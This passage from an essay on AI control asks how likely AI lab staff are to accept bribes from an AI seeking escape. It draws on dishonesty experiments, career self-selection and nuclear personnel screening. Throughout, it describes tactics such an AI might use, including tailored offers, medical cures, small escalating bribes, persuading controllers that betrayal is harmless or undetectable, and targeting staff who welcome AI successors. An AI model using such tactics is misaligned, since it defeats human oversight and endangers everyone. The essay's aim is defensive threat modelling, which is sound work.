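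The same reasoning applies to one person. In one version of Jones's model with a ceiling, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7. Suppose someone has 40 years left and values each year equally. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of their remaining life from 240 units to 280, while another 40 years at average consumption would raise it to 480. This person should accept up to a 14% risk of immediate death for the wealth, and up to a 50% risk for the extra years.

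In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people already alive count. A controller who agreed might help an AI escape in the hope of living longer, and might believe this would benefit everyone else too.

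However, an AI that stays under human control might develop the same treatments for everyone. It could then privately offer a controller only earlier access to them. That would matter little to a healthy 30-year-old but enormously to someone with a dying relative, like the guard in the first section, whose daughter cannot wait five years for a clinical trial.

The desire for status is different, because general abundance cannot satisfy it. If everyone's income triples, nobody moves up in rank. An AI could still help one controller get ahead of the others, for instance by supplying brilliant results to publish under their own name. But people who care about status also care what their colleagues think of them, and they would lose their colleagues' respect if they were exposed as traitors. Wanting status can therefore make the AI's offer more attractive to a controller while also giving them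 more to lose by accepting it.

The desire for power is harder to assess. The people who chose $100 billion valued power more than others did, but we can't tell from a lottery for money how many of those content with $10 million would like to govern a country. In Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier?*, Killingsworth estimates that about 75% of the link between income and happiness comes from having more control over one's own life. This fits the first position, because each person has only one life to run, which limits how much of that kind of control they can want.

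### Why an altruist may have the least bounded wants

Reynolds reports that people who chose the $100 billion prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems, although most of them would still have used it for themselves. Asked about their values, they cared no more about other people's welfare than anyone else did. They may have mentioned social problems more often because $100 billion is hard to spend on oneself, whereas the biggest change a person can make with $1 million is probably to their own life. The study is therefore weak evidence that unlimited wants for money are often altruistic. It could also miss altruists who chose a small prize because they need little for their own ideal life.

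Suppose a controller is content to live on her salary and cares most about preventing children's deaths. Suppose also that $5,000 prevents one death, and that each death prevented is worth 0.001 points to her, with the millionth counting as much as the first. Like the engineer, she would lose 90 points by betrayal. She would need $450 million to offset that loss, enough to save 90,000 children.

The altruist looks slightly harder to bribe than the engineer until both of them start to doubt that the AI will pay:

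| Believed chance of payment | Smallest offer the engineer accepts | Smallest offer the altruist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $316 million | $450 million |
| 1 in 2 | $10 trillion | $900 million |
| 1 in 10 | More money than exists | $4.5 billion |

When the chance of payment halves, the altruist needs twice as much money, because doubling the money doubles the good it does. The engineer needs over 30,000 times as much. Doubt about payment therefore protects well against ordinary greed, but much less well against someone whose cause grows in value with scale. The same is true of other deterrents. If better pay and a kinder manager doubled what each woman would lose by betrayal, the engineer would be almost impossible to bribe, but the altruist would still accept $900 million.

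In practice, the cheapest ways to save children would run out, and each further life would cost more to save. Other causes, such as the welfare of future generations or of digital minds, could use far more resources, and a controller devoted to one of them might still want more after an AI had offered her a galaxy.

Her concern for others can also be the best reason to refuse. If helping the AI added a 1 in 80,000 chance that it would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, more than the 90,000 she could save with $450 million. An altruist who takes that danger seriously should be very hard to bribe with money for her cause, but she loses this reason to refuse if she comes to believe that the AI is harmless.

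## Experiments on whether larger rewards corrupt more people

Experiments on cheating are closer to bribery than surveys that ask people to choose a prize, because participants can earn real money by doing something wrong. On average, cheating hardly rises with the size of the reward, which suggests that larger rewards don't tempt everyone more. Thielmann (2021), in *A Plea for Studying Qualitative Individual Differences by Default*, reports that about 25–30% of people lie when they can do so in complete anonymity, whether the lie earns them $1, $5 or $20.

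In a typical experiment, each participant rolls a die in private and wins money by reporting a particular number. Experimenters can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can estimate the share of the group, d, who would claim a win whatever they rolled. If one in six of the others wins honestly, the share who claim a win is d + (1 − d)/6. When 40% of a group claim a win, for example, d is 28%.

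Reward size seems to matter in some kinds of game. In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices and listed reward size among the factors that affect dishonesty. Larger rewards led to more lying in some games where one participant misleads another about which option pays better, but made no difference in several dice experiments. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial signs of publication bias, so the published averages for both kinds of experiment may be somewhat off.

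### Four responses to a larger reward

Average cheating can stay the same as rewards grow even if some people cheat more and others cheat less. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) tested for this in *Does everyone have a price?*, two experiments in which the same people played dice games repeatedly for different amounts, from €5 to €105 according to Thielmann. Repeated play gives evidence about individuals, because an honest player has only a 1 in 216 chance of winning a one-in-six game three times in a row.

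Hilbig and Thielmann found four types of people. "Corruptible individuals" cheated more as the reward grew, and "small sinners" cheated less. "Brazen liars" cheated for practically any amount, while "honest individuals" did not cheat even for the largest reward. Average cheating still showed no effect of reward size. Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty (2022) found in *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* that about 60% of participants did not reach the maximum reward.

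*Predictors of Bribe-Taking* (Vranka and Bahník, 2018) summarises earlier experiments as finding that, whatever the circumstances, about 40% of people are honest and 25% cheat, with the rest somewhere in between. The next table applies these rough shares to 200 people and splits the in-between group equally between corruptible people and small sinners. The numbers who cheat in those two groups are invented.

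| Type | People | Cheat for €5 | Cheat for €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest individuals | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazen liars | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Corruptible individuals | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| Small sinners | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Everyone | 200 | 80 | 80 |

The average cheating rate can understate the number of susceptible people. A briber who could choose the right amount for each person would win over 100 people instead of 80: the brazen liars, 25 corruptible people at €100 and 25 small sinners at €5. An experimenter who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that money makes no difference.

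The types also differ in how much an AI's wealth adds to the danger. A brazen liar would already take a bribe from any criminal with a little cash, so an employer has reason to worry about them with or without a superintelligent AI. Corruptible people hold out for bribes that only a richer briber can afford. Of the types seen in the laboratory, they most resemble the engineer in the first section, who refused $5 million and accepted $1 billion.

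Small sinners don't fit the model in that section, which assumes that the cost of betrayal is the same whatever the offer. For them, the cost seems to grow faster than the reward. That makes sense in a dice game, where the experimenter pays for every lie, so a bigger reward makes the same lie a bigger theft. When an AI offers a bribe, the harm depends on what the controller does, not on how much the AI pays. A small sinner might be horrified by an offer of $1 billion to release the AI but still skip a tedious safety check for $50.

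### When a reward reduces cheating

Kaushik and colleagues gave 284 students in and around Delhi five minutes to work on ten puzzles, then asked how many they had solved. None of the puzzles had a solution, so any student who claimed to have solved one was almost certainly lying. Every student received 250 rupees for coming, and half of them could earn another 50 for each puzzle they claimed. A student who claimed all ten would have received about $42 in total, in purchasing power. Some students handed in their puzzle sheets and others shredded them, which destroyed the evidence. The table shows the share of students who lied.

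| | No pay per puzzle | Pay per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Students handed in their sheets | 58% | 37% |
| Students shredded their sheets | 63% | 59% |

Pay reduced lying substantially among students who handed in their sheets and made little difference among those who shredded them. Students whose sheets might be checked may have been more reluctant to lie for money because that is closer to fraud, whereas a false boast about puzzles is embarrassing at worst. The study compared some pay with none, so it doesn't show that a large bribe works less well than a small one. Most of the lies were also modest, with about three quarters of the liars claiming one, two or three puzzles and nobody claiming all ten.

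Kaushik and colleagues describe a dice experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy that fits this explanation. In the usual version of the game, raising the reward from $1 to $5, $20 or $50 had no significant effect on lying. In another version, participants thought of a number before they rolled and then said whether it had come up, so no camera or hidden record could have exposed a lie. People lied more in this version at every level of reward, and they lied significantly more for $50 than for $5, although lying dipped at $20.

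So the fear of exposure may be hiding some of the effect of larger rewards. If so, betrayal probably also becomes riskier for a controller as the payment rises, since a sudden fortune is hard to explain to colleagues or the tax office. The lesson for employers is to keep the chance of exposure well above zero. If an AI could convince a controller that nobody would find out, a large offer might be much more effective than these averages suggest.

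The Delhi students also provide some evidence on whether contentment protects people. Those who were more satisfied with their economic situation told smaller lies, which fits the first position. However, those who thought they were richer than their peers were more likely to lie at all. Both findings are only correlations, but the second is a reason not to assume that well-paid staff are safe.

### Bribes that harm someone else

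Most dice games have no obvious victim apart from the experimenter. Vranka and Bahník designed a task in which taking a bribe usually harms a charity. Czech participants sorted 100 objects on a screen by colour, and each error took 200 points from a charity that started with 2,000. One object in five carried a number between 10 and 300. Participants could gain that many points by sorting the object by shape instead of colour, which was usually an error.

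The 197 people in the analysis took 15% of the bribes that would harm the charity, and 39% of the people never made it lose a point. Larger bribes were taken more often: for a given person, the odds of taking the largest bribe were about 13 times the odds of taking the smallest. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, someone who took the smallest bribe 2% of the time would take the largest about 21% of the time, not 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.6 to 67, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is very uncertain.

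The largest bribe was worth about $1.20, and each participant had only a 1 in 13 chance of receiving their winnings. Even such small differences in money changed some people's behavior. People also took longer to decide about larger bribes, even if they never accepted one, so a refusal is weak evidence that the person wasn't tempted.

Personality weakly predicted who took the bribes. Participants who scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, took a smaller proportion of the harmful bribes. The correlation was −0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, found a stronger link when they reanalysed 16 studies of cheating with 5,002 responses. Higher scores went with roughly half the odds of being dishonest (odds ratio 0.53). The typical reward in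 those studies was €5, so it is unclear whether the trait protects people as well against life-changing offers.

An AI might try to work up to a large bribe by starting with small ones. Bahník and Vranka (2022), in *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, tested a version of this with 297 people. Some saw only small bribes in the first half of the task and only large ones in the second. They were no more likely to take the large bribes than people who saw a mixture throughout, and may even have got used to refusing. But in the group that saw a mixture, people who had taken the previous bribe were about 8 percentage points more likely to take the next. Starting small may therefore help an AI only with people who accept the first offer.

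Thielmann, Böhm and Hilbig's *Buying Unethical Loyalty* (2021) put students in the position of a reviewer who discovers misconduct. In each of 144 pairs, the first student rolled a die and could claim a win of €10–15, offering the second a share. The second then looked at the die and either confirmed or denied the claim. Both were paid if the second confirmed it, and otherwise neither was.

The first players made 106 false claims, and the second players confirmed 91 of them (86%). Liars offered an average of 43% of their winnings, or around €5, while honest winners offered 28%. An increase of one standard deviation in the offer roughly doubled the odds that the second player would confirm the lie (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0).

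This is discouraging for a several-person rule, since the second player's only job was to check the first. But exposing the lie also left the partner with nothing, so some students may have been trying to be kind. The partner was also another student, not a machine asking for its freedom. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in games where people can profit only by lying together. About a fifth of the 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. Shalvi and colleagues suggest that collaboration gives people a justification for lying. If so, working in pairs may produce some of the clustering that weakens a several-person rule.

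### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value "protected" if a person believes nobody should trade it for anything else, however large the benefit. A controller who held loyalty to human control as a protected value, and acted on it, would have no acceptance threshold.

Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022), in *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, studied whether people who hold such values refuse bribes. They recruited 225 students at a French business school. Three weeks after answering a questionnaire about their values, the students played a bribery game. A third were "private citizens" who could offer bribes, a third were "public officials" who could accept them, and the rest made no decisions but lost money whenever a bribe succeeded. Each official said in advance which of 20 possible bribes they would take. The largest would have earned them an extra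 €5 after costs.

Of the 76 students who played officials, 63 (83%) were willing to take at least one of the bribes. Whether they had agreed in a questionnaire that one should never sacrifice integrity, no matter the benefits, did not predict their choice. The average student had leaned towards agreeing with such statements, so many who agreed must have been willing to take a bribe of a few euros. But the questionnaire had also described two cases of bribery at work, and students who found these more blameworthy and outrageous were less likely to take a bribe in the game.

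These feelings predicted whether an official would accept a bribe at all, but had little to do with how large the bribe had to be. That fits the idea of a protected value, which should lead someone to refuse a trade at any price, not just demand more. But only 13 officials refused every bribe, and Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect weak relationships reliably. The game also carried no risk of punishment. Some of the students who took bribes may have seen it as just a game, in which case their protected values would not have affected their decisions.

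The best evidence on whether people still refuse to lie when the stakes are higher comes from Hilbig and Thielmann's experiments, in which some people stayed honest despite having the chance to win more than €100. Shalvi and colleagues cite the same work for people who turned down €150 for a single lie. The experiments can't show whether these people would refuse any amount or would lie for, say, €1,000.

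One reason to doubt that a protected value would hold against every offer an AI could make is that the AI can offer things that are themselves protected. Many parents would say that their child's life has no price. If an AI offers the guard in the first section a cure for his daughter, he has to choose between his integrity and her cure, and we can infer little about that choice from his refusal to sell his integrity for money.

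The protection also depends on seeing the act as wrong. In Vranka and Bahník's task, people who considered bribe-taking immoral took fewer bribes, but the average participant did not think it dishonest to take points at the charity's expense. Participants answered after the task, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. An AI might therefore do better by changing how the controller sees the act than by raising its offer. It could present the favour as harmless or even as a moral duty, and a controller who believed it might never feel that their integrity was at stake.

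### From €100 to a fortune

The largest rewards in Hilbig and Thielmann's experiments were about 20 times the smallest. An offer of $1 billion would be about ten million times the largest. All three controllers from the first section might appear honest in a dice game, because €105 is worth almost nothing to them. On their scales, it is worth 0.001 points to the reviewer and 0.03 to the operator, and the engineer does not care about sums that small. But a large enough bribe would corrupt both the operator and the engineer.

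People also risk very little by cheating in a laboratory. Shalvi and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from people who act alone and face no risk of detection or punishment. In The Conversation's *Would you resort to bribery?*, a corruption researcher argues that a simulation can't reproduce the pressures on someone who might lose their career and the respect of their peers. The lack of risk suggests that experiments overstate how easily people are corrupted, whereas the small rewards suggest that they understate it. We don't know which error is larger for controllers of advanced AI, or even whether the people who cheat in experiments are the ones who would be corrupted in that role. Vranka and Bahník cite a study in which cheating in the laboratory predicted fare dodging on public transport, but that is also a petty offence.

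The type of reward may matter as much as its size. *Beyond monetary value*, a 2024 study of cheating in a task about judging gender, found that the type of reward influenced cheating more than the size did, and that people could justify cheating for intangible rewards more easily than for money. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) found that people cheat more readily when cheating lets them be charitable at no cost to themselves.

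Good character may also protect people less when someone else benefits. Thielmann (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, reports that the correlation between honesty-humility and cheating was −0.35 when only the liar gained, but −0.16 when another participant gained too. An AI could offer medicine for a relative or money for a cause, so staff hired for their honesty might still betray the group out of compassion, even if they would never steal.

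Tail risk depends on rare people, and it would be hard to measure how common they are even in an experiment with enormous rewards. Suppose that 300 people received a genuine offer of $1 million for a serious betrayal and all of them refused. If 1% of people would accept such an offer, a sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time, so the result could not confidently rule out 1%. A share that high would be dangerous in a large group. Ruling out a share of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would require about 3,000 people to refuse, and the experimenters would need $3 billion available in advance to pay everyone who might accept.

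## Who chooses to work on frontier AI

The risk formulas depend on p, the share of susceptible people in the population that controllers come from. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, three stages of selection separate that population from the general public. People decide whether to apply to the few companies that build these models, the companies choose among the applicants, and managers later decide who gets the most access. At each stage, susceptible people may be more or less likely than others to get through.

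Suppose 1% of people have a trait that makes them five times as likely to enter a profession. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the trait. If 5 of them enter the profession, along with 1 in 1,000 of the other 99,000 people, then 5 of the 104 entrants, or nearly 5%, have the trait.

More generally, if a fraction p of the public has a trait that multiplies a person's chance of entering by k, the trait's share among entrants is kp / (kp + 1 − p). For rare traits this is about k × p. The next table is for a lab with 1,000 controllers, assuming that 1 in 1,000 members of the public is susceptible.

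| Susceptible people's chance of entering, compared with others | Share of controllers who are susceptible | Risk of at least one susceptible person | Risk of a susceptible fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as high | 1 in 5,000 | 18% | 0.002% |
| The same | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.05% |
| Twice as high | 1 in 500 | 86% | 0.2% |
| Five times as high | 1 in 200 | 99% | 1.2% |

Self-selection affects fixed pairs most, because the chance that both members are susceptible rises with the square of the share of susceptible people in the field. If susceptible people are five times as likely as others to enter it, the risk from fixed pairs is about 25 times higher.

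### Honesty and the choice of a career

Dishonest people seem to prefer government jobs in some countries and avoid them in others. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) studied 669 final-year students in Bangalore, who each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results for money. About 34% reported totals that only 1% of honest people would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

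Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses. Researchers had checked their attendance at random over two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, so the game weakly predicts conduct at work.

In Denmark the pattern is reversed. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had 862 students of law, economics and politics in Copenhagen guess 40 dice rolls. The students saw each result before they reported their guess, so they could cheat without being caught. Those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, and the rest 46%.

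These effects are much weaker than the fivefold difference in the example above. About 53% of the Danish students who almost never cheated preferred public service, compared with roughly 35% of those who cheated at least half the time. But a small difference between averages can be larger in the tail, as the bell-curve example in the second section shows. The gap of 10 percentage points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If recruits' average reluctance to betray were that much lower, the susceptible share would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 435, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 controllers is susceptible would rise from 63% to 90%.

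Pay seems to partly explain why the two countries differ. New Danish graduates earn about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month less in the public sector. This puts off the people who care most about money, and those people cheated more. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which sector they would choose at various hypothetical salaries. As public pay rose, the group choosing public jobs became less honest on average, and once public pay was 10,000 kroner a month above private pay, that group was less honest than the one choosing private jobs. Governments in many poorer countries pay more than private employers. Corrupt officials may also have more to gain there, but the Danish experiment could not test that.

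However, higher pay does not necessarily attract worse people. Hanna and Wang cite field experiments in which recruiters for public jobs attracted more capable applicants, who cared no less about others, by changing what they told potential applicants.

### Bankers and their employers

Finance, like frontier AI, offers high pay and prestige, and researchers have argued for a decade about whether it attracts dishonest people or makes people dishonest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, while those who had answered questions about other things, such as watching television, reported 51.6%, which is consistent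 with honesty. This suggests that the bank's culture caused the dishonesty, since similar employees appeared honest when they had not been reminded of work.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) describes a larger study of 1,282 participants, including 768 bankers, in which reminders of work made no significant difference. But only 2 of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached agreed to take part, and banks with an honest culture may have been the most willing.

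Unlike those two experiments, *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) followed people into the industry. In 2013 the researchers had 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt play a game in which one player sends another up to €8, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. The third of the students who were keenest to work in finance returned about 30% less than the third who were least keen. Six years later the researchers reached 86% of the students again. Those who had started their careers in finance had also returned about 30% less in the 2013 game than the others.

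Gill and colleagues knew both what the students wanted and where they ended up, so they could look for a separate effect of hiring. Among the third who were keenest on finance, those who got finance jobs had returned about half as much as those who went elsewhere. Employers had apparently failed to screen out untrustworthy applicants, and may even have favoured them. But the comparison involves only about 76 people, and some of those who went elsewhere may have changed their minds about finance rather than been rejected.

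*Attracted to money and risk* (Deter and van Hoorn, 2021) also suggests that bankers differ from other people before they enter finance. It used surveys of 465 German bankers from 2000 to 2017 and found that their stronger tastes for risk and money were already present. But high pay is only one influence on who applies. Gill and colleagues cite a study in which police applicants were more trustworthy than high school students of a similar age. That result is encouraging for jobs whose main appeal is protecting others.

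### Staff at AI companies

AI companies pay like banks but describe their purpose more like that of a public service, so people could join for the money or for the stated purpose. There is little direct data on their motives. AIWI, which studies how AI staff raise concerns, has invited employees of six leading developers to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish a report.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. When asked for their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. A controller who does not fear a catastrophe is easier to bribe into releasing an AI, but someone who worries most about misinformation may still think releasing it is reckless. We can also learn little about the big labs from this sample, because 77% of respondents worked at universities or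 research organisations.

Opinions on AI risk vary by type of job. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. If the same is true inside the labs, the engineers who maintain the systems may fear an AI escape less than the safety researchers do.

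The Next Web reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter in 2026 warning that AI development could outrun control. The letter shows that many lab employees share this concern, but not what those who didn't sign think.

A few prominent people in AI think it would be fine for AI to succeed humanity. According to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that it would be wrong to restrain the rise of digital minds. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes Turing Award winner Richard Sutton as an advocate of similar views, and he has compared creating AI to having children. The Journal essay calls this a niche position.

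Self-selection could matter a lot here, because people who welcome AI successors have an unusually strong reason to work on AI. If only 1 in 10,000 members of the public held this view, but they were 50 times as likely as others to join an AI company, a company with 2,500 employees would have about 12 of them. Most might never do anything forbidden, since a person can welcome AI successors and still want humanity to choose them openly, but an AI asking these employees for its freedom would not need to offer them money.

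### What high pay does

*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. More than 2,500 employees stood to gain from its planned stock market listing. When SpaceX listed its shares, about 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million.

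The Danish results suggest that pay on this scale attracts more applicants who are mainly interested in money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company's interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

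The question is sensible, but candidates can easily prepare for it, and some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One candidate who admitted he would be unhappy thought the interviewer disliked his answer. In Hanna and Wang's study, asking nurses directly about their attitudes to bribery did not predict which of them were fraudulently absent, but the dice game did.

High pay also protects a company because staff have fewer unmet wants and more to lose. An engineer with $20 million in unsold shares would risk most of it by helping an AI escape. Once she has sold them, that deterrent is much weaker, although she still has little need for money.

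Some people still worry about money after they become rich. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026), a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers said that successful engineers with a lot of company shares very often ask what would happen if their luck changed. There may be an amount of money that would satisfy them, but it could be far more than they have now.

It is also hard to tell what the founders want by looking at their wealth. Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Fore puts Amodei's fortune at $15.5 billion, so he would keep about $3 billion. The pledge suggests that a person's desire for private luxury has a limit, but a philanthropist, like the altruist in the third section, can always use more money.

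### The offers Meta made in 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers for a new superintelligence group, with packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The offers provide rare evidence of how much AI researchers differ when offered a fortune, but little evidence of whether anyone would take a bribe, because they were lawful.

The most famous offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Tulloch refused. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that the value of any package depended on the share price, according to Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*. Tulloch joined Meta a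 few months later. His old company said he was leaving for personal reasons. His terms at Meta are not public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. He may have received a better offer or changed his mind about the first one.

Other researchers responded differently:

- Matt Deitke, who was 24, reportedly refused $125 million and then accepted $250 million, with $100 million of it guaranteed in the first year. Oneindia adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met him in person between the two offers.
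- Several of Tulloch's colleagues reportedly refused between $200 million and more than $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025).
- Meta reportedly contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10 of them.

If the figures for Deitke are right, the smallest offer he would accept was between $125 million and $250 million, although the guarantee and the meeting may also have influenced him. That is at least 12 times the $10 million that would have satisfied most people in the lottery study. But he was comparing Meta's offer with whatever else he could earn, so we can't conclude that his wants are unbounded, or even unusually large.

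The refusals are just as hard to interpret. A co-founder of a fast-growing startup might turn down $1 billion because he loves the work or because he expects his own shares to be worth more. Only the first reason would protect a lab if an AI made him a better offer.

Still, the outcome fits the "one exception" argument. Zuckerberg had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, and for a time none accepted. A recruiter who needed only one of them would have succeeded by waiting. Unlike a controller who receives a bribe from an AI, these researchers had no reason to report the approach to anyone who could stop it, because changing jobs is legal.

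Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Axios concludes that companies can buy researchers' time but struggle to secure lasting allegiance. This would be a problem for an AI that needed years of help, but not for one that only needed someone to change one setting, even if that person regretted it the following week.

Even a lawful job offer can lead someone to leak their employer's secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple staff. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. A candidate questioned this way could reveal a secret without ever deciding to betray their employer.

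### People who came for the mission

Some AI staff have changed employers over safety. Fortune (2024) describes Jan Leike, who worries that AI could destroy humanity, as one of several leaders to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to safety also appears to have attracted some top engineers, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Amodei believes the company kept its staff through a sense of mission, without trying to match Meta's offers. He has an interest in saying so, and staff who expected their shares to soar also had a financial reason to stay.

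If people like Leike are common among controllers, self-selection could make a lab safer than a random group of the public. Such people fear the outcome that a bribe would buy, so they would have a great deal to lose by accepting one. They may also be quicker to report an approach, which mattered more in the second section than the number of controllers did. Because they share a mission with their colleagues, they would also lose their colleagues' respect if they betrayed it.

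However, devotion to a mission protects human control only while the person thinks that control serves the mission. A researcher who joined to prevent a catastrophe might help an AI escape if it convinced her that her own company was about to cause one. Money would not tempt her, and she might see the act as what she took the job to do. Ambition can work in a similar way. Top researchers told Axios that they also want computing power, a say in what their company builds and the freedom to work in their own way. An AI might be able to offer some of this without paying anyone.

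Moves between labs also don't remove susceptible people from the industry. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 controllers, of whom 1 in 1,000 is susceptible. If cautious people gather at one lab, the share might fall to 1 in 5,000 there and rise to 9 in 5,000 at the other. The one-person risk then goes from 63% at each lab to 18% at the cautious lab and 83% at the other, but the chance that at least one lab has a susceptible controller stays at 86%. This sorting helps the public only if the cautious lab's AI is the more dangerous one.

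### Promotion into the posts with most access

The effects of entry and promotion multiply. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of the public is susceptible, and that susceptible people are twice as likely as others to join a lab and then three times as likely to rise into one of 20 posts with the power to release its AI. About 6 in 1,000 people in such posts would be susceptible, and the chance that at least one of the 20 was susceptible would be 11%, compared with 2% if susceptible people were as likely as others to join and rise. If managers recognised susceptible people well enough that they were only a third as likely as others to rise, the chance would be 1.3%, even with susceptible people still twice as likely to join.

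It is unclear which of these is closer to the truth. People with unlimited wants tend to value power and success, so they may be more likely to seek promotion. If they were twice as likely as others to win each of three promotions, their share would grow from 32%, the American figure in the lottery study, to 79% at the top. Most of them would never take a bribe, but an AI with a great deal to offer would find more people at the top like the engineer in the first section, whose price was $316 million.

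There is little direct evidence on promotion. The closest is the 2014 bank experiment, in which Cohn and colleagues found that traders, asset managers and others in core business units were more dishonest than staff in support units such as human resources. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, income and experience. Dishonest people may have sought the core jobs, managers may have preferred them, or the work may have made people less honest.

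An employer also knows more about the people it promotes than about the people it hires. A manager who has worked with someone for five years has seen how they behave when they are tired, overruled or passed over. And a lab that needs only 20 people for its most sensitive posts can reject anyone it doubts. It loses this advantage if it promotes mainly for technical brilliance, or if staff change employers so often that nobody has known them for long.

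Founders don't go through this process. They have access because they started the company, and they often choose the people who would have to judge whether founders should keep that access.

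## Screening nuclear weapons staff, and the limits of screening for rare traits

An employer can look for unreliable people among its staff and keep them away from the most sensitive work, instead of relying only on the right people to apply. The United States has done this for decades with the people who handle its nuclear weapons. The armed forces run the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for their nuclear staff. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP) for people who work with nuclear explosives or with large quantities of the material that goes into them.

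### How the two programmes work

Nobody may take up a nuclear post in the armed forces without certification. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides after a background investigation, a check of medical and personnel records and an interview. The most sensitive posts are called "critical". People in these posts could, together with others, cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon (Abrams, 1991, *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*).

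Certified people then remain under observation. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) sets out the current rules for the Air Force and Space Force. Every certified service member takes a drug test each calendar year. They must report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's reliability, including any medical treatment they receive away from the base. Failing to report may put their own certification in doubt. Anyone who goes more than 60 days without observation, for instance on a deployment, can return to nuclear duty only after the unit rechecks their records and the certifying official interviews them.

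A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them at once for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. Decertification goes further and needs approval from a more senior official, although a decertified person can return if the problem has gone away. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, lists grounds on which commanders must decertify someone, including drug dealing, the loss of a security clearance and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. The last ground lets a commander remove someone without proving misconduct. The Air Force also tells commanders that decertification is not a punishment, which should make them less reluctant to use it.

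The Energy Department appears to examine its staff more closely. It says each certified person has a medical assessment, a psychological interview, a supervisor's review and a security file check every year. They also take a psychological test every three years, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. A supervisor who has good reason to think someone is unreliable must immediately stop them from doing sensitive work and bar them from the area, even with an escort. Removal does not in itself affect the person's pay, and they can appeal if they lose their certification.

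Before adding a new kind of post to the programme, managers must check whether physical barriers, procedures or other controls could make the screening unnecessary. An AI company could do the same check for its own posts, since the risk depends on how many people have access as well as on who they are.

### Whom the armed forces removed, and why

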